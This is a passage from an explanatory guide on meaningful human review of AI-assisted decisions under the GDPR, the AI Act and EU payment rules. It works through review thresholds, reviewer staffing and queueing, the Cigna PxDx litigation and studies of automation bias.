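Refusing a visa or imposing a penalty has a legal effect and is therefore significant. Under the ICO's draft, organisations should judge whether other effects are comparable by considering the impact on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant, while film recommendations usually are not. A decision that is trivial for most people can be significant for a child or someone else at risk.

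The payments company may therefore find decisions about people where it did not expect any. Withholding a freelance translator's fee might be one, because the translator may need the money for rent, but paying a supplier company is not. The company should treat "pay" and "hold" as separate outputs, even though the same agent proposes both.

### Rating the harm

Besides the size of a possible loss, the rating should reflect who bears it and whether anyone would notice it in time. If the company pays a regular supplier twice, it can usually deduct the excess from the next invoice, but money paid to a fraudster is probably gone. A wrongly rejected job applicant could in theory get another chance, but neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to discover the mistake. An organisation should call an error reversible only if it can say who would discover it and how.

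For the examples used so far, the procedure might give these results:

| Output | Significant decision about a person? | Harm if it is wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment to a supplier company | No | The company loses money, some of which it may recover | One reviewer above a money threshold |
| Change to a supplier company's bank details | No | Every later payment may go to a fraudster | One reviewer, whatever the amounts |
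| Very large payment to a new supplier company | No | A large and probably permanent loss | Two reviewers |
| Holding back a freelancer's fee | Possibly | The freelancer may be unable to pay bills | One reviewer, before the hold starts |
| Refusal of consumer credit | Yes | The applicant goes without the money | One reviewer for every refusal, unless the lender relies on an exception to Article 22 |
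| Face recognition match that staff act on | Usually | Staff stop or exclude the wrong person | Two people under the AI Act, with exceptions |

### When a review is worth its cost

Where the stakes are purely financial, the company can calculate its money threshold. It needs four figures:

- p, the chance that a proposed payment is wrong
- V, the value at stake, meaning what the company loses if the wrong payment goes out
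- c, the cost of one review
- d, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change or reject

Without a review, the company loses p × V per payment on average. With a review, it spends c and still loses p × (1 − d) × V on the errors that the reviewer misses. The review saves money when

c + p × (1 − d) × V < p × V,

which simplifies to

p × d × V > c.

Under a value-scaled threshold, the money or harm at stake determines whether one person, two people or nobody reviews an output. Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong, that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones and that a review costs €3. The company should then review payments above €3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7), or about €857. Reviewing a €10,000 payment prevents an average loss of €35, while reviewing a €200 payment prevents an average loss of 70 cents, less than the €3 the review costs.

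The result is only as accurate as the four figures used to calculate it. V should exclude any money the company can expect to recover, so a duplicate payment of €5,000 to a regular supplier may put only €1,000 at risk. The cost of a review should include the cost of correct payments that reviewers stop by mistake. The chance of error varies between payments. If 5% of payments to newly changed bank details are wrong, the threshold for those payments falls to about €86. The catch rate is the hardest figure to obtain, and the company has to measure it by testing its reviewers.

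### Why the formula cannot justify a weak review

If the catch rate halves to 35%, the threshold doubles to about €1,714. The formula therefore leads to less review as reviewers get worse, and to none if they catch nothing.

It makes sense not to pay for a check that does not work, but the catch rate depends largely on the company, which decides how much time reviewers have, what they see and how well they know the suppliers. A manager who used the formula to argue that poor reviewers are a reason to let more payments through would be treating that rate as fixed. On a €10,000 payment, raising the catch rate from 35% to 70% prevents a further €17.50 of expected loss, so the company could spend five times as much on each such review and still save money.

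The threshold is also a poor measure of the quality of the review. If reviewers glanced at each payment for 24 seconds instead of examining it for four minutes, the review might cost 30 cents and catch 7% of errors. Both figures would be a tenth of what they were, so the threshold would still be €857. But on a €10,000 payment, the four-minute review saves €32 after its own cost, while the 24-second review would save €3.20. The company should first choose the kind of review that saves the most on the payments that matter, then calculate the threshold.

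For a significant decision about a person, a very low catch rate suggests that the reviewer has no real influence on the outcome. The organisation then has to improve the review or accept that the decision is solely automated, even if a better review would cost more than it saves.

### How people and errors get under the line

The formula applies to each payment separately, so anyone who can divide a payment can avoid review. A €9,000 payment is far above the company's threshold, but if it is split into eleven payments of about €818, each is below the threshold and no reviewer sees any of them. An agent can also split large sums without anyone intending it, for example by creating one payment per delivery instead of one per month.

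A fraudster who knows or guesses the threshold can invoice €850 at a time. Card criminals already do something similar. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) summarises a report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank, which found that card fraud often consists of repeated small transactions designed to avoid detection or exploit exemptions from security checks. Fraudulent credit transfers were less frequent but cost much more per case in most countries. A company that pays its suppliers by transfer therefore has good reason to review large payments, but the card findings suggest that a threshold will also attract small fraudulent ones.

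Unintentional errors can do as much damage if they repeat. Suppose the agent misreads one supplier's invoice format and adds a €40 delivery charge to 300 small payments a day. By the formula, no single payment is worth a €3 review, yet the company loses €12,000 a day. The formula leaves out that finding one such error can lead the company to the cause of all the others, which makes finding it worth far more than €40.

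### Closing the gaps

A cumulative limit per payee catches split payments. The company adds up everything it has paid to a payee since a person last reviewed a payment to that payee, and sends the next payment to a reviewer if it would take the total over €857. If the €9,000 is split into eleven parts, the agent can make the first payment of €818, but the second stops for review. The reviewer needs to see the whole series, because each part may look ordinary. The limit also creates some extra work on regular suppliers. For example, a supplier paid €100 a day would come up for review at every ninth payment.

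The company also has to decide what counts as the same payee. A similar question arose over the limits on small payments, when a credit institution asked the EBA whether they applied to an account as a whole or separately to each authorised user, and whether to count cards and transfers together. For supplier payments, it is sensible to keep one total per supplier and another per receiving bank account, because a fraudster can pose as several suppliers and collect all the money in one account.

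A reviewer can find recurring errors by checking a random sample of the payments below the threshold. Suppose 1,500 of the company's daily payments are below it and the reviewer examines 30 of them, at a cost of €90. If the delivery-charge error affects 300 of the 1,500, the reviewer will almost certainly catch an instance on the first day, even if they notice the error in only 70% of the affected payments they examine. At the same rate, if an error affects only 15 payments a day, the chance of catching it is about 19% on any one day and about 88% over ten working days. The sample must be unpredictable, and the reviewer must be able to reject the payment and have the cause of the error fixed.

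Some payments deserve a review because they are unusual, whatever their size. Plausible triggers include a new supplier, changed bank details, an amount unlike the supplier's earlier invoices, and several payments just under the threshold. The triggers should come from the payment records, not from the agent's confidence estimate, because an agent that has misread an invoice may report high confidence in the wrong figure.

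The company must also make sure that a payment doesn't change after a person approves it. It could copy a rule from EU payment law. When a customer confirms an online payment with a security code, the code is valid only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. For a batch, the code covers the total amount and the named payees. An approval step that worked the same way would stop anyone from getting approval for a harmless payment and then changing the account number.

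### A waiver that depends on the fraud rate

That rule comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which also has a well-developed legal model of a threshold. The regulation sets rules for banks and other payment service providers on strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. It does not tell the payments company which payments its own staff must approve, and authentication is not a review of an AI system's output. But the legislators had the same problem as the company, because checking every small payment would be a nuisance and checking none would invite fraud.

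A provider may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30 if it also limits either the total of earlier payments since the last authentication to €100 or their number to five. A thief could therefore spend at most €130 under this exemption with the first limit, or €180 with the second, before having to authenticate. For contactless payments in shops, the corresponding limits are €50 per payment and either €150 or five earlier payments. The Commission set the online limits lower because fraud is slightly more likely when the payer is not physically present.

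Larger online payments can go through without authentication only if the provider's fraud rate is low enough. The more the provider wants to exempt, the lower the rate has to be:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

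A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt payments of up to €250. If the rate rises to 0.08%, the provider must report this to its supervisor immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 and regains it only after a quarter at or below that rate. The exemption never covers a payment that shows warning signs, such as abnormal spending, a known fraud pattern or a payee in a high-risk location. An auditor must check the method and the reported rates every year.

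This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the company's formula, which gives a company a higher threshold, and so less review, when its reviewers work badly. The fraud rate is the value of all fraudulent online payments of a given type divided by the value of all such payments, and the EBA has confirmed that it includes payments that customers authenticated. A provider whose authentication works badly therefore loses part of its exemption.

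The payments company could adopt a similar rule. It might keep its €857 threshold only while the share of money lost to errors stays below a limit set in advance, and halve the threshold after two quarters over that limit while it finds out what the reviewers are missing. It would need random samples to find the errors, because a supplier that is overpaid may never mention it, whereas banks learn about much of their fraud from customer complaints. The company should also record errors above and below the threshold separately, as the regulation requires for authenticated and exempted payments, because good results on large payments could otherwise hide growing losses on small ones.

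The European evidence on these rules is encouraging but limited. The EBA (2025) reported that authentication still worked against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. Fraud across the European Economic Area stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, although the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that small contactless payments, which are exempt from strong authentication, made up 79% of card transactions without it in 2024, and that criminals exploit the exemption. The 79% is a share of transactions, not of fraud, so it does not show that the exemption does more harm than good.

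Criminals increasingly trick people into authenticating payments themselves, and they can trick a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer who sees only a convincing false invoice will probably approve it, and so will a second reviewer who reads the same invoice. Phoning the supplier on a number the company already had is more useful than adding a second reviewer.

The limits and rates above still apply in December 2026, but the law behind them is about to change. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October. Parliament has tentatively scheduled its final vote for 14 December, and most of the new rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

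The compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) still bases exemptions on fraud risk, amount, recurrence and payment channel, and adds whether the payer is a consumer. It leaves the figures to new standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. A&L Goodbody expects in *PSD3 and PSR* that these standards may set different limits for consumers and businesses. Under the same compromise text, a provider that cannot show that anyone monitored a payment for fraud must refund the payer, so missing records would count against the provider, much as they did against Uber in Amsterdam.

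### When to use two reviewers

The payments company can use the same formula to decide when to add a second reviewer. If the first reviewer catches 70% of errors, only 0.15% of the payments that reach the second are still wrong. A second review with the same cost and catch rate is then worth its cost for payments above about €2,857. This optimistically assumes that the second reviewer is as good at finding the errors the first one missed. A forgery that fools the first reviewer tends to fool the second too. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the threshold rises to €10,000. The company will benefit more if the second person checks something different, such as whether the goods arrived.

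The AI Act requires two people to confirm an AI system's output in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5) of the European Commission's consolidated text, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the rest of Article 14, the rule will apply to these systems from December 2027.

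A stadium example shows why a second check is useful. Suppose the law allows the operator to use face recognition to find banned fans, and the system wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand. With 50,000 visitors, it flags 50 innocent people at every event. If an employee compares the images and wrongly confirms one false match in ten, security staff will stop five of them. A second employee who makes mistakes independently at the same rate would reduce this to one person every two events. But if the second employee sees that a colleague has confirmed the match and goes along with it, the number stays close to five. The requirement that the two employees check the match separately is therefore the most important part of the rule.

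Article 14(5) applies to every identification the deployer wants to act on, however confident the system is. It has no monetary threshold and does not allow the deployer to check only a sample. Matches that nobody acts on need no confirmation, so the amount of checking depends on how many matches the deployer wants to act on.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is uncomfortable because a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The likely justification is that a second qualified person is not always available when officers must act quickly. The exception removes only the requirement for two people. The system must still allow effective human oversight, so an authority cannot use the exception to act on matches that nobody can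 check.

### Why the lender cannot use a money threshold

If the lender applied the payments company's method, it would probably review only applications above, say, €5,000. Suppose it earns €30 on a €500 loan, 5% of its refusals are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of these and an eight-minute review costs €6. Reviewing a refusal then recovers about €1 in lost profit on average. By this method, the lender should review a refusal only when the loan would have earned it more than about €171.

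But V in this calculation is the lender's loss, and the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal. Someone who needs €500 to repair the car they drive to work may lose their job over it, while someone who wants €15,000 for a new kitchen may only be annoyed. The lender rarely knows enough about the applicant to put a euro value on this harm, and the amount of the loan is a poor guide.

Under the ICO's draft, if similar decisions affect some people significantly and others not, an organisation should apply the safeguards to all of them unless it is confident that it can accurately tell the two groups apart. The lender cannot tell them apart from a loan amount. The draft also lists refusal of online credit as a significant effect, without setting a minimum sum.

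Reviewing a random sample does not solve the lender's problem either, because under the ICO's draft the decisions that nobody checks still lack meaningful human involvement. If reviewers carefully examine 60 of the day's 600 applications, the other 540 decisions are still solely automated. An EU regulator would very likely reach the same result, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects each person individually.

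Spot checks are a poor substitute for individual reviews, but they are still a good addition. The lender can use them to find out whether reviewers are missing errors or whether the model treats some group of applicants badly.

### The case for concentrating attention

A serious argument against making people review everything is that they may catch fewer errors. Suppose 30 of the lender's 600 recommendations are wrong on a given day, and 20 of these are among 150 files that the lender can recognise as difficult. The four reviewers could examine those 150 files properly if each worked for five hours. If they caught 70% of the errors in those files, they would correct 14. If they instead glanced at all 600 files and caught one error in ten, they would correct three. A rule that leads the lender to choose quick glances at every file therefore seems to protect applicants less well.

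An opinion piece in the Observer argues that a person can read the output of five AI agents but can only sample the output of 30, and that with 300 nobody reads everything. It recommends making a named person responsible for each system, with the authority to change it or shut it down, as a manager answers for a team without reading every email. This is sound advice for many uses, including supplier payments, and it is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

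The argument is weaker when the system helps to choose the difficult files. A lender might send reviewers the applications that score close to the cut-off, assuming that clear cases are safe. But errors in the data can occur at any score. An applicant whose credit record contains someone else's unpaid debts may score far below the cut-off and look like a clear refusal. In the example, the 450 files that nobody opens include ten wrong recommendations, and the 14 corrections made elsewhere do not help those applicants.

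EU law nevertheless lets an organisation concentrate human attention on some decisions. It can do so when its outputs are not significant decisions about people, or openly under one of the exceptions in Article 22. If automated decisions are necessary for its contracts, the lender could let the system accept straightforward applications and have people decide the rest, so the system alone would never refuse anyone. The automatic acceptances would still need the exception's safeguards, because a loan that someone cannot repay is also harmful.

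A British lender has more freedom under the new UK rules, but according to the ICO's draft, strict conditions still apply to decisions that use special category data, such as health information. The lender would also have to tell applicants that no person had reviewed their case and give them a way to get a review.

The Platform Work Directive does not let platforms choose which decisions a person must approve. A delivery platform may use software to pick out suspicious accounts, but it can reduce the work of its human decision-makers only by making the software flag fewer accounts.

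## Calculating how many cases reviewers can examine

Once an organisation has decided which outputs a person must approve, it can work out how many reviewers it needs. It compares the number of outputs it sends to reviewers in a given period (approval volume) with the number of cases the available reviewers can properly examine in that period (review capacity). If volume exceeds capacity and the organisation changes nothing, reviewers can keep up only by spending less time on each case.

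For decisions about people, shorter reviews also weaken the claim that a person took part in the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set no standard review time, but in its consultation draft it warned that with daily quotas or other targets, reviewers may not have enough time to make a well-informed decision, or may not use the time they have. It suggested asking how long reviewers usually have, whether that suits the kind of decision, how many cases they assess on an average day and whether they must reach a daily minimum.

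*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement of its final guidance, repeats that time pressure on an employee can affect the decision. The authority has also cited the guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration about automated risk selection, so organisations should be ready for a regulator to ask these questions.

The hypothetical lender receives 600 applications a day and has four reviewers, so each has an effective quota of 150, even though the lender has never told anyone to approve a minimum number of files. Discussing the AI Act, the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna says approval easily becomes a formality when an employee receives hundreds of recommendations a day, has little time for each and is held accountable for speed.

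### How long a proper review takes

The lender's logs show how long its reviewers take when they are short of time, so they are a poor guide to how long a review should take. It can find out with a trial:

1. Draw a random sample of past applications and investigate each one thoroughly, so that the lender knows which recommendations were wrong.
2. Give the files to experienced reviewers, with their usual screens and documents and no target for speed.
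3. Time each review from opening the file to writing down the reasons. Include the time spent asking the applicant for information and rereading the file when the answer arrives.
4. Compare the errors that quick and slow reviews found.
5. Run part of the trial at the end of the working day, when people are tired.

The sample should contain hard cases in their normal proportion. If hard cases are rare, the lender can time extra ones separately and weight their review times by how often such cases occur.

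Suppose that 70% of files take five minutes, 20% take ten and 10% take 25, mostly because the reviewer has to contact the applicant. The average is eight minutes, although the typical file takes only five. The lender must plan with the average, because the hard files take a large part of the total time. If it planned with five minutes, it would conclude that ten reviewers are enough when it needs 16. It also should not turn the average into a limit, since a reviewer who has to finish every file in eight minutes will cut short the ones that need 25.

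Because review times vary this much, the trial has to be fairly large. If the lender timed 100 files, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 6.8 to 9.2 minutes, so the lender would need between 13 and 18 reviewers. With 400 files, the interval would narrow to about 7.4 to 8.6 minutes, or 15 to 17 reviewers.

### Staffing the two examples

The basic calculation is

reviewers needed = approval volume × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has for cases.

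If the lender's reviewers work 7.5 hours a day and spend 70% of that time on cases, each has 315 minutes a day for review. Reviewing the 600 files takes 4,800 minutes, so the lender needs 15.2 reviewers, or 16 in practice. If it also wants to keep 15% of their case time free, each reviewer has about 268 minutes and the lender needs 18.

| Reviewers at work | Minutes available per file | Files they can properly examine in a day | Share of capacity that 600 files use |
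|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 157 | 381% |
| 16 | 8.4 | 630 | 95% |
| 18 | 9.5 | 708 | 85% |

The lender therefore has about a quarter of the reviewers it needs. Better training or stricter instructions cannot close a gap of that size.

The payments company is in a much better position because it can let small payments through without review. Reviewing all 2,000 of its daily payments at four minutes each would take 26 people. If an average of 250 payments a day exceed its money threshold, reviewing only those would take 1,000 minutes, or 79% of four reviewers' capacity.

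But the company also wants to check a random sample of 30 smaller payments. That raises the total to 1,120 minutes, or 89% of the reviewers' capacity, so the company needs a fifth reviewer to keep 15% free. Unusual payments and changes to bank details add work, especially if the reviewer has to phone the supplier.

### Why a team that is just large enough falls behind

Sixteen reviewers could examine 630 files a day, slightly more than the 600 that arrive. They would still struggle to keep up, because applications arrive unevenly and some take much longer to examine than others. When several files are waiting, reviewers cannot recover the time they spent idle earlier.

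Simple queueing arithmetic shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Take a single reviewer, and let ρ be the load, the share of their case time that the work fills. Let L be the average number of cases in front of the reviewer, including the one on the screen. A new case has to wait for those L cases and then for its own review, so it stays for L + 1 reviews. New cases arrive at an average rate of ρ per review, so ρ × (L + 1) of them arrive during its stay. When the queue is stable, that number must equal L:

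L = ρ × (L + 1), which gives L = ρ/(1 − ρ).

At 85% load, L is about 5.7, and at 95% it is 19. If reviews average 8 minutes, a new file waits about 45 minutes at 85% load and just over two and a half hours at 95%. Increasing the work by about an eighth therefore more than triples the wait. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that many reviews are short and a few long, which is roughly true of the lender's files.

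Cases wait much less when a team shares one queue than when a single reviewer handles them, because a long case occupies only one member of the team. Under the same assumptions, the average wait is about one minute with 18 reviewers and about eight minutes with 16. Random variation within the day is therefore a small problem for a large team, and peaks and absences matter more.

Suppose that 800 applications arrive on Monday, after the weekend, and 550 on each of the other four days, so the daily average is still 600. A team of eighteen reviewers ends Monday with 92 applications left over and clears them on Tuesday, while a team of sixteen has 170 left and needs until Thursday. If one of the sixteen is ill all week, the others carry about 50 applications into the next Monday, and the backlog grows for as long as the team is one person short.

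Fatigue can have the same effect. If reviews take ten minutes instead of eight during the last third of the time each reviewer spends on cases, sixteen reviewers can examine only 588 files a day, fewer than the lender receives.

The figure of 18 also covers only reviewers who are at work. If each reviewer is absent on one working day in eight because of leave, illness or training, the lender has to employ 21 to have 18 present on average.

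### Reviews that took seconds

Reporting and litigation about Cigna, a large US health insurer, show how short reviews can be. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a claims process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

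That totals about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent four minutes on each claim, they would have needed 20,000 hours, or roughly 90 doctors doing nothing else for two months. The former Cigna executive who developed the process acknowledged to ProPublica that manual reviews would require hiring many more medical directors, which he called inefficient.

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the number of claims also raises doubts about how closely they were reviewed. ProPublica reported that one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Even if the doctor spent 315 minutes a day on nothing but these claims, that would leave about six seconds for each. A regulator or claimant who knows the number of decisions and reviewers can do the same calculation for any approval step.

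The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which is similar to the pressure the Dutch authority warns about. It estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

Cigna's best defence is that it did the medical thinking earlier, when it wrote its coverage policies. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it argued that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable policy and other basic information before they approved a denial, and that PxDx was meant to speed up the approval of covered services. Checking whether two codes match can be quick, but it could not have shown that one patient's $350 vitamin D test was justified. He had taken the test because his doctor suspected a deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna denied the claim but eventually paid, after an outside doctor read his medical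 record and found the test justified.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They relied partly on Cigna's insurance policies, which they said promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did use the system. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of this promise, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

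The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the doctors had reviewed anything. He dismissed all the patients' claims for the benefits themselves. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on her claims. The surviving claims concern Cigna's duties in managing the health plans and California's law on unfair competition.

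In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status in late October. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October, Cigna members asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

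None of this is precedent in the EU. The Californian ruling depends on US law and the wording of American health plans, and it does not settle how long a review must take. It is still evidence of how a judge may react to a company that promises that a person will decide but provides only a signature. A European lender that tells applicants a person approves every decision should expect them to ask what that person did.

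European regulators have also dealt with very short decision times, such as the one-minute refusal in the KSV1870 case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on moderators at a large social network, who typically had only a few seconds to judge each post that an algorithm had flagged. The researcher found it hard to call these moderators actual decision makers.

More time does not help if reviewers have to agree with the system. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. An organisation with such a target could double its reviewers without making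 their reviews more meaningful.

### What to do about a shortage

The lender has several ways to respond to its lack of reviewers. The last column concerns the GDPR's rules on significant decisions about people.

| Response | What it costs the lender | Lawful for decisions about people? |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | 14 more at work each day | Yes |
| Accept fewer applications | The income from up to 443 applications a day | Yes |
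| Send decisions more slowly | Longer waits for applicants | Yes, if the delay does not itself cause serious harm |
| Improve the case files | Software and a new trial | Yes, if reviewers still examine each case |
| Automate under an exception to Article 22 | Explanations, and staff to deal with requests for review | Only if an exception applies and the safeguards work |
| Stop using the system | More credit officers | Yes |
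| Approve every file after a glance | Nothing at first | Very likely not, without an exception |
| Review some refusals and send out the rest unread | Little | Not without an exception |

Adding enough reviewers to examine the 443 files that four people cannot reach would cost about €2,660 a day at €6 a review, or about €4.40 for each of the 600 applications. Spare capacity would cost extra. New reviewers also need training and the authority to overrule the system, which take time to arrange.

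The lender could reduce the number of cases by advertising less or withdrawing a product that attracts many applications. It would lose business but treat the remaining applicants properly. Rejecting some applicants by a fixed rule before they reach the AI system is not a safe alternative, because the rejection may itself be a solely automated decision.

Sending only the difficult files to reviewers also saves less time than the number of files suggests. The earlier estimate, that four people working five hours each could examine 150 difficult files, used the average time per file. With the times from the trial, the 150 slowest files would take 2,400 minutes, or ten hours for each of the four. To keep to five hours each, the lender would need eight reviewers, and it would still need an exception to Article 22 for the refusals that nobody examined.

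*Slower output.* Delaying decisions can help the lender handle a busy day, but not a permanent shortage of reviewers. If the four reviewers examined every file properly and left the rest waiting, the lender would have a backlog of about 4,430 files after ten working days, and someone who applied then would wait more than five weeks. The lender could also hold back the system's recommendations until reviewers have time for them, which would relieve the pressure on staff but not shorten the wait. Delay is more dangerous when the system has already blocked someone's account, because the harm begins before the review, as the Uber fine shows.

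*Better case files.* Reviewers spend time opening documents and comparing figures. If the software showed the applicant's payslips next to the income the model had used, an average review might take six minutes instead of eight, and the lender would need 14 reviewers instead of 18. A new trial would have to show that reviewers still found as many errors. With only four reviewers, the average would have to fall to 2.1 minutes, with no slack. That is hard to imagine when a tenth of the files take 25 minutes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer. If the same AI system summarizes the file, the summary may repeat its mistake.

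The lender could let the system decide if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies. It could argue that automation is necessary for its contracts, but a staff shortage is a weak argument for that when it could hire more people. It would also have to offer human review on request and explain its decisions. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch authority sees the explanation as a way for people to check that the data are accurate and the processing is lawful, and to exercise their other rights.

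The lender should also calculate its capacity for these requests. If it refuses 300 applicants a day and a disputed refusal takes 20 minutes to review, four people could handle 53 requests a day with 15% slack. That is enough if no more than about 18% of refused applicants ask for a review. If only 5% asked, as Cigna expected for its own denials, there would be 15 requests a day. A rate that low could mean that most people accept the decision or that they do not know they can challenge it. The AI Act's oversight duties would still apply from December 2027.

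*Not using the system.* If a credit officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application without the system, the lender would need about 45 officers, again with 15% slack. With the system and proper reviews, it needs 18, so the system saves the work of 27 people. Comparing the 45 officers with today's four reviewers would suggest a saving of 41, and a lender that bought the system on that basis may find that it is not worth the price.

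The payments company can respond more freely to a shortage because it mainly risks its own money. At the end of the month, 500 payments might exceed its threshold in one day, while five reviewers can examine only 393. The company could leave the rest until the next day if they are not yet due. It could also raise the threshold for a day, or have reviewers start with the payments where an error is most likely and would cost most. Freelancers' fees should not be ranked this way, because they may involve decisions about people.

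## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs, and what helps them disagree

Reviewers approve many wrong outputs even when they have enough time for every case, for reasons that hiring more reviewers does little to fix. Some trust the system more than their own judgement, or fail to set aside the score they saw first. Others approve out of habit, stop looking for errors because they rarely see any, or know that disagreeing will get them into trouble.

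### Relying on the system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

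| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the study as evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to automation bias. The percentages do not predict how many errors a hospital would miss, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

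In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with error-free advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that deployers can't count on a general course on AI to make their reviewers sceptical.

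Reviewers can also miss that a whole set of recommendations is unfair. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending in Italy and Germany. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system not designed to do so, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, the professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations to the unfair ones. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system discriminated. The fair system led to less gender bias, although the professionals' own biases still affected their choices.

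This is hard for the hypothetical lender because discrimination rarely shows in a single file. A refusal can look reasonable and still belong to a pattern in which women get fewer loans than men with similar incomes. Finding that pattern requires comparing outcomes across groups of applicants, which a reviewer looking at one file cannot do.

### Anchoring on the score

People tend to judge later information against what they saw first, an effect called anchoring. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a screen that labels someone a potential fraudster before the reviewer has read anything else. It also describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership at 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may defer to the score because a number seems easier to defend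 than an impression.

An experiment cited in the draft shows that even an accurate score can distort a decision. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about detaining defendants before trial and granting government loans for home improvements. Seeing an algorithm's risk estimate made participants better at predicting outcomes. But it also made those deciding on loans more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the detention cases, the estimate made participants more sensitive to risk, which slightly widened the gap between Black and white defendants.

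The lender's reviewers might therefore refuse too many people even if every score were right. A prominent figure for the risk of default can lead them to give too little weight to other factors that the lender's policy requires them to consider, such as a new job or a loan nearly paid off.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

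Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. They let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the additional misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. Briefly delaying approved payments and giving reviewers a button to withdraw their approval would be a simple way to catch slips, but it would not help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

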